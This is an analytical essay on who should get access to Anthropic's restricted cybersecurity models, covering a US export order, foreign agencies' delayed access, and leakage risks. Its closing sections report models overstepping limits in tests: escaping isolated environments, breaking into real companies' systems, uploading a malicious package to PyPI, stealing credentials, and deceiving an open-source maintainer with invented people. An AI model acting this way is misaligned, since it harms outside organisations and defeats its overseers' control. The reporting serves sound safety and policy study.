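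The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* argues that access followed the export rule, since American security firms had it and a European agency did not. Two confirmed names are too few to establish a pattern. The export rule also cannot explain who kept the preview, because it did not apply to that model. If Anthropic withheld the preview from ENISA, it went further than the letter required, perhaps out of caution or because of unpublished conversations with officials.

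Some members added their own restrictions. JPMorganChase, one of the original Glasswing partners, blocked its Hong Kong staff from using Anthropic's models. Companies that fear breaking an export rule may exclude more people than the rule requires, especially when the government can change it at short notice.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce imposed the ban through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

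It cited two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

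Neither provision settles whether a Canadian who types a question into Fable 5 has received an export. Unlike a machine, knowledge can reach a foreigner without leaving the country, so US law also covers some disclosures made inside the United States. If a company in Ohio shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to India. The law goes by the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so for someone born in India who has since become Canadian, the export would be to Canada.

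A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Giving a foreign employee the model's weights would probably count as a release, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But users of a hosted model never see its weights, design or source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

Commerce's export office said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. All three opinions were still on its website when it sent the letter to Anthropic. In 2016 it added that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

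This exclusion weakens a possible argument from Commerce that access to a hosted model releases the technology bit by bit. Users can ask the model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of using. But if sharing object code is not a release even though source code could be reconstructed from it, hosted access should not be one just because users could distil the model.

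A different argument, suggested by Rozenshtein, is that a model's answer might itself be an export if it helps someone build controlled software. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some software for carrying out cyberattacks. The argument fits testing groups better than ordinary users, because members ask for exploits and receive them. It would also allow narrower rules, under which a foreign member could get help repairing code but would need a licence for a working attack. Commerce did not rely on this argument. Its letter restricted the models as a whole and did not specify any outputs or any controlled item they would help build.

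The letter was also unusual in treating all foreigners alike. Section 744.22 is aimed at the intelligence services of particular countries, but Commerce used it to exclude Britons and Australians along with Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person. Commerce had also never before treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Trump administration rescinded the previous administration's rule on weights in 2025, before it had taken full effect.

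There are clearer ways to restrict hosted access. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring foreign remote use of controlled technology under export law. The bill suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked this power. Mayer Brown also points to a temporary category in the export rules for items that don't yet have their own classification. If Commerce published technical thresholds there, a foreign firm would at least know in advance which models it might lose access to.

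The courts have not resolved the question. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate law protects from some sanctions. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion the access it wanted. There is no reported ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, so Commerce could use the same legal theory again.

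### The G7 talks and ENISA's wait

The ban came just before a summit of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, at Evian in France, where the talks covered access for "trusted partners". Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, attended on 17 June. Nine days later he signed an exemption that covered American organisations. Any promise that allied leaders may have obtained from him had no effect on that exemption.

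Allies gained access slowly, as ENISA's experience shows. At the end of May, Anthropic told the European Commission that the agency could join Glasswing. ENISA would have been the first EU body to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). After the ban, the agency learned that it would not get access. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

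The export ban covered only 18 of those days. Another 72 passed between the end of the ban and the Commission's announcement. Contracts, security checks and Anthropic's continuing talks with the US government about international partners may each have added to the delay, but neither the company nor the government has said how much.

ENISA got Mythos 5 after Anthropic had replaced it with Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September. *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reported that the agency still had no access to the newer version. Access to Mythos 5 was useful because an older model can still find serious flaws, but ENISA had to rely on it to prepare for attacks using the newest models.

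According to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an EU spokesman said that ENISA had received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before Anthropic gave it access to Mythos 5. The two cases are not fully comparable, because GPT-6 Astra is a general model that OpenAI was releasing to the public, whereas Mythos 5 was available only to approved partners and had fewer safeguards. The spokesman did not say whether ENISA's version of GPT-6 Astra was less restricted than the public one. Still, OpenAI's decision shows that a leading American developer could work with an EU agency while the new US framework was in place.

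### The UK institute and Mythos 5.1

AISI, the British institute, has a stronger record with Anthropic than ENISA does. It had already worked on Mythos Preview and on Fable 5's safeguards, and its investigation of an incident in July confirms that it was testing Mythos 5 that month (AISI, 2026). At the time, Anthropic described the organisations with restored access to Mythos 5 as American, so the US government's list did not keep out all foreign testers.

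The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before the launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a major release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist and following the Trump administration's lead. The Cabinet Office did not dispute the report, but said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

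The table shows what ENISA and AISI had received by 10 September 2026.

| Model | ENISA | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Invited to join Glasswing in late May, excluded after the June ban | Tested in April |
| Mythos 5 | Testing by 10 September | Testing in July |
| Mythos 5.1 | No access | Not provided before launch, according to the Financial Times |
| GPT-6 Astra | Access granted before Mythos 5 | Tested before public release |

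Anthropic has not explained its decision, but government pressure is one possibility. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, expects more exclusions of this kind because the US government increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset. Officials who take that view may see a foreign institute's early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Government pressure would also fit the wider restriction on Mythos 5.1, which only selected American organisations could use in early September, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

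Another possible reason is the July incident. In 10 of 122 test runs at AISI, models took 19 actions that the testers had not authorised, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls. Anthropic may have wanted better containment at AISI before sending a stronger model.

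That would be a reason to exclude any laboratory with weak containment, but it would not by itself justify treating foreign laboratories differently, because Anthropic had similar problems at home. On 9 September it published a review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during tests that should have been cut off from it. Without knowing how the American testers had secured their systems, outsiders cannot tell whether AISI lost access because of its security or its nationality.

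In either case, the exclusion had a practical drawback. Testers who receive a model before launch can find weaknesses in time for the developer to change the safeguards. AISI had earlier worked with unfinished Anthropic models and internal security information, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. If AISI gets a model only after release, it can still report problems, but people will already be using the flawed version. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a worrying precedent and noted that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI, its American counterpart.

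### Who should have the final say

The decision to admit a foreign firm could rest with the developer alone, with the developer and its government, or with an independent body. Anthropic's initial selection of Glasswing members in April came closest to a decision by the developer alone. The framework in the June order gives the government a formal role. Anthropic has suggested an independent body as an alternative.

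A developer knows its model, can see how members use it, and can decide quickly. If the Australian grid operator in the earlier example applied, Anthropic could judge its team and security without considering whether Australia and the United States were on good terms. But a developer may not know that a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated an applicant, and it has a commercial interest in pleasing large customers. It also does not have to explain its decisions. Anthropic gave no public reasons for its decisions about Mythos Preview in June or about AISI in September.

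Governments can fill some of these gaps. American intelligence agencies may know about a threat to the grid operator that the operator has not noticed, and officials can ask their Australian counterparts to help check the firm. But the US government's first duty is to Americans. The June order gives nobody a right enforceable in court, so a rejected Australian firm would have little chance of challenging the decision. Because the criteria are unpublished, the firm might not know what to improve.

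A foreign firm could also lose access because of a dispute between the US government and the model's developer. Before the export ban, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, which was fighting the decision in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. A foreign company that relied on Anthropic could therefore lose its tools while a competitor that used OpenAI kept similar ones. This seriously weakens the argument that government involvement makes access decisions more principled.

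An independent body could apply published criteria to every developer and every applicant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside testing shortly before the ban. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he wanted a qualified third party to test models for cybersecurity and biological weapons dangers, loss of human control, and the ability to automate research that could speed up these risks.

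Under Amodei's proposal, testers would assess whether a model was safe to release, and the government could block it if they found unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Whether a particular Australian company should have the model early is a separate question. To answer it, an independent body would need staff who could investigate companies abroad, and probably access to intelligence that governments are reluctant to share.

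An independent body would also need legal protection. If it approved the grid operator and Commerce then sent the developer another "is informed" letter, the developer would have to obey the letter. The body could publish its reasons, which would make a political veto more embarrassing, but it could not prevent one unless Congress limited the grounds on which the government may intervene. Anthropic asked for something close to this on the night of the ban. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

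## The case for admitting foreign firms

The main argument for admitting foreign firms is security. People in different countries run the same software, and only a local firm can test some of what they run. Supporters also argue that excluded firms may buy or build substitutes, that member firms gain a commercial advantage, and that governments have less reason to cooperate over a model's risks if they can't examine it themselves. Several of these points came up in spring 2026, when foreign governments were trying to get access to Claude Mythos Preview.

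### Who asked for access and who received it

Within two weeks of the April launch, Anthropic had received many requests for access or information from governments and companies, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*. Anthropic said that it was keeping the group small for safety and security reasons, and that not everyone who asked had the expertise to evaluate such a model safely. Britain was the only country besides the United States to gain access, through AISI.

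The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times that month, but they could not agree on how to share the model. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, did not receive it either, though she met Anthropic staff in San Francisco to learn how it worked. Canada's finance minister compared the threat to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and the European Central Bank began asking banks about their defences. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* reports that Germany's central bank urged European governments to request access so that their banks could protect themselves.

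In May, when no EU government or company appeared to have Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI offered European partners GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for vetted defenders. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said the latest tools should be available to Europe's "many defenders, not just the few". Tech Brew suspected that competition with Anthropic was as much a motive as diplomacy. Anthropic had discussed testing European banks for flaws Mythos had found, but it skipped a European Parliament hearing on the model's risks.

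Applicants had been lobbying Anthropic for two months when it expanded the group in June. The expansion brought the total to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Anthropic did not publish a full list, so outsiders cannot compare the requests it accepted with those it refused. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was accepted but had to wait until September for a model.

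### Flaws in shared software

If a restricted model helps the German manufacturer of water-plant controls find and repair flaws faster, every customer that installs its updates benefits, whether in Ohio or Bavaria.

Software is shared in this way. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of flaws that Claude models have found in open-source code. It includes entries for LibreOffice, an office suite run by a foundation in Berlin, and DHIS2, a health information system from the University of Oslo used by health ministries in dozens of countries. It also lists wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an attack on wolfSSL that would let someone forge the certificate showing that a bank's website is genuine.

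However, the argument applies to rivals as well as allies, because many Chinese banks and energy companies also run software in which Mythos found flaws. Anyone who wants to admit German firms but not Chinese ones needs a further reason, such as a difference in what the firms might leak.

There is good evidence that members find flaws. By late May, Anthropic and the early partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives later totals from Anthropic of at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, and another 5,500 from scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical. The figures rely on a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Most foreign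 members joined in June at the earliest, so American firms probably found most of the flaws.

### How many flaws get repaired

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it or blocks the attack. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the surveyed partners said how many flaws they had patched. The best public evidence therefore comes from open-source software, for which Anthropic's dashboard gives a figure at each stage.

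| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report, sometimes without prior review | 5,087 |
| Maintainers responded | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

An outside count by the security researcher Patrick Garrity is less favourable. He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that maintainers had received reports of 4,866 more. Between early September and 2 November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total but marked only 15 more as fixed.

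Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why VulnCheck counts 217 fixed flaws and Anthropic counts 629. VulnCheck counts entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic counts every reported flaw that has a patch, even if the maintainer never answered the report. By VulnCheck's count, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, and by Anthropic's about 12%. VulnCheck also compares its 217 with all 37,966 findings, which makes the fix rate look worse than it is, since maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. But even by Anthropic's count, about seven in eight reported flaws have no known patch.

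Some reports also waste maintainers' time. The project behind the data transfer tool curl, led by the Swedish developer Daniel Stenberg, had published 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. Its maintainers decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. Having someone check reports before they arrive would probably help a project like this more than membership of a testing group.

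These figures cover only open-source software, where volunteers often do the repairs. They exclude fixes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Companies can be much faster. In three weeks, users of Claude Security, a scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws, which Anthropic attributes largely to businesses repairing their own code. The tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, so the result does not show that those businesses needed Mythos, but it does support choosing members that can repair their own code.

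The number of repairs is also a poor measure of how many attacks they prevent. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of them. Maintainers may have patched some of the others before attackers could use them, but many would probably never have been used. The benefit of admitting a new member depends on how many flaws it finds, how exposed its systems are, and how attractive those systems are to attackers.

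### When patches are enough

The main objection to admitting foreign firms is that they can benefit without access to the model, by installing patches. For widely used open-source software, this is largely true. A Firefox user in Peru received Mozilla's repairs through an ordinary update, and Anthropic could find the flaw in DHIS2 without giving Mythos to any of the health ministries that use it. Since October, open-source maintainers have also been able to ask Anthropic to scan their projects. Patches take time to reach users, but American organisations outside the group face the same delay.

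With commercial software, the objection is a good reason to leave out a supplier's customers but not the supplier. SAP, the German business software company, keeps much of its source code private, so an American member cannot examine that code as thoroughly as SAP can. SAP's customers could rely on patches, but to produce them SAP would need to use the model itself or have someone it trusted do so.

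Relying on suppliers' patches fails for code that only one organisation uses. A bank may still run a payment system that its own programmers wrote thirty years ago. Nobody else has the code, so no outside supplier will send a patch. Patches also don't correct mistakes in how equipment is set up. A grid operator can install every update and still leave a control terminal reachable from its office network, and only a test of that network would reveal the mistake.

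Firms outside the group cannot get all of the model's benefits through software patches. At one Glasswing bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

Instead of getting access to Mythos itself, a foreign bank could use the public model, Fable 5, or hire a security company that has access. But Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards at launch might divert some legitimate security work to a weaker model. Hiring a security company works better, if the bank is willing to show it the code. However, a bank in Jakarta might well hire a local company, which would itself be a foreign firm that needs access.

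### Systems, languages and equipment abroad

Glasswing's launch partners could test browsers and cloud platforms, but not a Japanese bank's internal systems or a Kenyan mobile payment network. Foreign members could find out whether the model and its safeguards work as well in those settings. A tester in Tokyo could check, for example, whether a classifier that blocks a request for malware in English also blocks it in Japanese.

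This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Glasswing's published totals don't show how many flaws foreign members found that American members would have missed. AISI's work on Fable 5's safeguards is better evidence for the value of a skilled, independent team than for the value of a foreign one. Foreign utilities could fill the first group's gaps in power and water, but American utilities with the same equipment could too.

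A developer could also hire speakers of other languages and buy foreign equipment to test in its own laboratory. Hiring speakers may be enough to cover languages, as a few fluent testers can try many requests. Buying equipment helps less, because the weaknesses of an electricity substation may come from how engineers connected and configured it over decades, which a new device in a laboratory would not reproduce. Testing the substation itself requires the operator's permission and people who know how to avoid causing a blackout.

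A firm with valuable systems may not be ready to use the model. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* describes large Japanese organisations, including major financial institutions, that struggle to use such tools. They need their own security specialists and must connect the model to private source code. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, sells help with this, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulty. Still, the curl reports suggest it is right about the need for expert checking. A developer choosing between two foreign banks would probably do better to pick the one with a capable security team, even if the other had more customers.

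### Substitute models built abroad

A firm that cannot join a testing group may look for a similar tool elsewhere. If it finds one, the original developer loses a customer and any control over how the firm uses the technology. Excluded countries may also develop their own alternatives, as Britain did with the atomic bomb after the United States cut off cooperation in 1946.

Two launches in June 2026 seemed to show this happening. On 22 June, ten days after the US export order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Sakana AI released a system called Fugu. The same week, the Beijing company 360 Security launched Tulongfeng, a vulnerability-finding tool that it said rivalled Mythos. In *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, Constantin (2026) presented both as filling a gap that the order had created.

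Fugu is a language model trained to direct other models. It either answers a request directly or divides the work among several models, then checks and combines their results. If one provider cuts off access, Fugu can send the work to another. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* cites the export order as a reason to want such a system.

But the order did not cause Sakana AI to build Fugu. The company had already tested it with nearly 500 users, and the system was based on research papers that first appeared in December 2025. The order may have affected the launch date, and it certainly gave Sakana AI a selling point. The causal claim is even weaker for 360 Security. Anthropic did not offer its models in China before the order, so a Beijing company could not have joined Glasswing anyway. Two weeks was also very little time to develop a competitor to Mythos.

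Fugu was also less independent than its marketing suggested. At launch it relied heavily on other companies' models, which did not include Mythos or Fable. It could protect a customer against losing one provider, but it would have far fewer strong models to choose from if the US government restricted all the leading American developers at once.

Sakana AI followed in July with Fugu-Cyber, a version for security work. It scored 86.9% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can confirm real vulnerabilities in large codebases, and 72.1% on CTI-REALM, which tests whether it can turn threat reports into detection rules. These scores were comparable to those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, although neither benchmark measures everything an attacker or defender does. Sakana AI reviews each applicant manually, but a Japanese bank could now apply to a Japanese company for a model with some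 of the same abilities, three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

Exclusion could drive customers away even if it doesn't cause new models to appear. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI now that they have seen the United States withdraw access without notice. Neil Shah of the market research firm Counterpoint called the ban "a great move for China" in *Fortune* (2026). These are predictions, and Chinese open models were already popular in many developing countries because they offered good performance for the price. A company or government that changed suppliers because of the order would be better evidence.

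Substitutes for Mythos would also have appeared if foreign firms had been admitted. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models are 6 to 9 months behind the leading closed ones. Giving Mythos to some foreign banks would hardly have slowed the laboratories building rival models.

Membership can still affect which of these models foreign firms buy. A Japanese bank that can use Mythos has less reason to pay for an alternative, as long as it expects to keep its access. If Washington can cancel that access overnight, the bank should probably have a second supplier anyway. The developer and its government would have to offer stable terms as well as membership to reduce demand for substitutes.

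### Commercial advantage and concentrated power

Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, which sell security products around the world, were among Glasswing's launch partners. A competitor in Finland or Israel did not have access to Mythos Preview. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also need a developer's permission to use the best models. Tech Brew suggested that American banks might gain a similar advantage over European ones.

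The size of the advantage is hard to estimate. Axios wrote in June that the thing to watch was whether members would build products that firms without access could not match. Finding more flaws does not prove that members have built such products, because customers also care about price, service and reliability. Any advantage should shrink as other models catch up. It is likely to matter most to security companies, which could sell the model's abilities directly, and less to a water utility with no local competitors.

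Some critics object more generally to the concentration of power. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, objected in April that a company could restrict access on its own, using criteria that were "opaque and unappealable". The Stimson Center adds that export controls and government reviews concentrate power in a few US agencies as well as in the companies.

One of its examples is Fable 5's safeguard against distillation. At first, the system passed suspicious requests to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after launch. This shows that a developer can control the quality of people's access to a model, as well as whether they have access. A testing group could have the same problem if members didn't know which version of a model they were using.

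Admitting more foreign firms would not remove this power, since the developer would still choose them. It might also increase inequality abroad. If Anthropic admitted Japan's largest bank, that bank would gain an advantage over smaller Japanese banks, and the six-person testing firm in Nairobi would be no better off. Published entry conditions address the complaint more directly, because a rejected firm can see what it needs to change. Anthropic's access tiers are an improvement in this respect, but they do not limit its power to withdraw access.

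The Stimson Center accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos, the first model of its kind, may have been right. For the longer term, it favours open models, faster patching and stronger defences. It criticises the Trump administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the budget of CISA, the agency that helps defend American infrastructure. The repair figures support at least its call for faster patching. A foreign open-source project with hundreds of unanswered reports might benefit more from money to pay a maintainer than from access to a model that finds more flaws.

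### Cooperation and common evidence

Governments are more likely to agree on how to respond to a dangerous model if they agree on what it can do. They may find results from their own experts more convincing than a foreign company's announcement. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview gave Britain such evidence in April, and Britain's AI minister said the country was taking steps to protect its critical infrastructure. The European Commission, which had no access, could say only that it was assessing the possible implications.

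Chatham House argues that excluding allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared emergency, such as an AI-enabled financial crash. Such a crash could cross borders because banks in different countries lend to one another and use common payment networks. If a model found a weakness in one of those networks, regulators in several countries might have to decide within hours whether to shut the network down. The decision would be easier if they already understood what the model could do and knew whom to call.

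However, this is mainly an argument for admitting public testing institutes rather than private firms. AISI published its results, so a French official could read them without any French company having access. A private member might keep its findings secret to protect its reputation or its customers. There is also little evidence so far that access has made any government more cooperative. The EU welcomed OpenAI's offer, but that doesn't show that it changed any policy in return.

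Firms can still provide evidence that institutes cannot. AISI's test on a simulated network showed what Mythos Preview could do against a weakly defended system, but the European Central Bank needs to know how real banks would cope. A bank that has tested its own network with the model can judge that far better than one that has only read about the model. Membership could require banks to share their results confidentially with their regulators, because otherwise the main beneficiary would be the bank itself.

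Foreign governments may have other ways to get access to the models. Tech Brew expected the EU's AI Act to let officials demand access to the most powerful models from August and fine developers that refused up to 3% of global revenue, but was not sure they would comply. Such a demand could give regulators access to a model, but it would not let European banks use it on their own systems.

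## What can leak from a testing group, and the case against foreign members

Every organisation that joins a testing group exposes the model to more people, computers and suppliers, any of which may leak something. The harm depends on what leaks. Someone who stole a copy of Claude Mythos 5 would have the whole model permanently, while a leaked flaw in a water-plant controller loses most of its value to attackers once customers install the patch. Most objections to foreign members concern only some of these leaks.

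### Five kinds of leakage

A testing group can leak the model's files, access to the model, the answers it gives, the flaws it finds, or knowledge of what it can and can't do.

| What leaks | Who could leak it | Does hosted access prevent it? | How someone might notice | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's files | Insiders or intruders at the developer or its cloud provider | Mostly, because members never receive the files | Large data transfers, or a copy running elsewhere | No |
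| Unauthorised use | Members, contractors, or anyone who takes over an account | No | Unfamiliar users or devices in the logs, or a tip-off | It can stop further use, but users keep what they learned |
| Answers used to train a rival model | Members who send large numbers of requests | No, but monitoring and limits make it harder | Unusually broad patterns of requests | It can close the account, but the rival keeps its model |
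| Unpatched flaws | Anyone who reads the findings | No | Often only when an attack occurs | A patch removes most of the danger |
| Knowledge of the model's abilities and weaknesses | Testers and the developer's own staff | No | Rarely at all | It can repair some weaknesses, but nobody forgets a useful research idea |

A foreign bank with hosted access would have to break into the developer's or a cloud company's servers to copy the weights, and membership would do little to help it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which serve the model to other members from their own clouds, probably have much closer access to the weights than any foreign bank would.

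Distillation needs a large and varied set of the model's answers. A grid operator checking its control software may send many requests, but they will mostly be about the same code. A member asking about chemistry, tax law and computer graphics would stand out. The developer would notice only if it monitored members' requests, and it could do little about answers the member had already saved.

Unpatched flaws are more dangerous in the short term. In June, a US official told the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had identified vulnerabilities in classified government systems (Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026)). A list of those vulnerabilities could be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than access to the model, because the service would not have to search for them itself. Most members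 hold less sensitive lists. A Danish hospital group that scans only its own code can leak only its own weaknesses, but a leak from a security company that scans widely used software can expose everyone who uses it.

Knowledge of the model is harder to define. It includes jailbreaks, which a developer can often fix, as Anthropic did with the one that Amazon's researchers found. It also includes how a developer built its model or sped up its research. A rival that learns which approach worked can skip the ones that failed, and the developer can't undo that advantage with a later update.

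### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The only publicly known case of unauthorised use of a Glasswing model began on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the group. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since the announcement. The Next Web describes the forum as a Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic.

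The users showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to Bloomberg's source, they had not used the model for cybersecurity and had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that they reportedly stayed away from offensive tasks to avoid detection.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors' environments. It had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. VKTR reported that, as of late April, Anthropic had not confirmed whether it knew exactly how the users got in, whether it had cut them off, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published a fuller account since.

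If the reports are right, Anthropic's monitoring may have discouraged the worst misuse without revealing the intruders. A system that looks for dangerous requests would not normally flag a stranger who asks harmless questions. To find such a person, the developer has to compare the people using an account with the people it approved, for contractors as well as members. Two weeks of undetected use would also have given a more hostile group plenty of time to find and save exploits.

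David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, was not surprised by the leak. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, he points out that thousands of people at the member companies probably had access, and argues that every addition to the group made a leak more likely. This is a good argument for keeping groups and teams small, but it applies equally to American and foreign members if the same number of people get accounts.

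Lindner also said that if a random forum could get in, China must already have done so. That is a guess, because the forum had a member who worked for the right contractor, and Chinese intelligence may not have had someone similar. But he is right that the public would be much less likely to hear about it, since spies have no reason to show a journalist their access.

### Harm caused by the tests themselves

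A test can harm outsiders even if no participant leaks anything. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a zero-day vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. One agent entered another organisation's system because the system held information related to the benchmark the agent was trying to solve, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

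Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. All six runs took place in or through test environments belonging to Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations. The models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which the player must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but they did have one because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

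In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. It broke in, took passwords and other credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The model eventually identified the system as real in all four runs, but it never stopped the attack for that reason.

Mythos 5 caused damage less directly. It found instructions for a fictional company's employees to install a software package that did not exist, so it wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library of software for the Python programming language. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 stole that company's credentials and used them to get further into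 its systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was still in a simulation.

The third model, an internal one Anthropic had built for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic suggests that newer models may behave better in this situation, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

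The models got in through weak passwords, exposed web pages and other basic openings, none of which required the skills that made Mythos famous. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the attacks, and neither had Anthropic, although the earliest run dated from April. Anthropic's July search also missed a set of transcripts. In August it found a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the same evaluation partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

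In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed poor operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later explanation fits the Opus 4.7 runs better, because a wrong belief about the internet connection can't explain why the model carried on after it had recognised a real company.

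The incidents are a reason to be careful about which organisations run agents that attack computer systems. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what these models did. Members with permission to develop exploits work without some of those safeguards, so they depend more on the test environment being properly isolated. A bank that asks the model to read its source code creates much less danger of this kind than a firm that sends an agent into a network.

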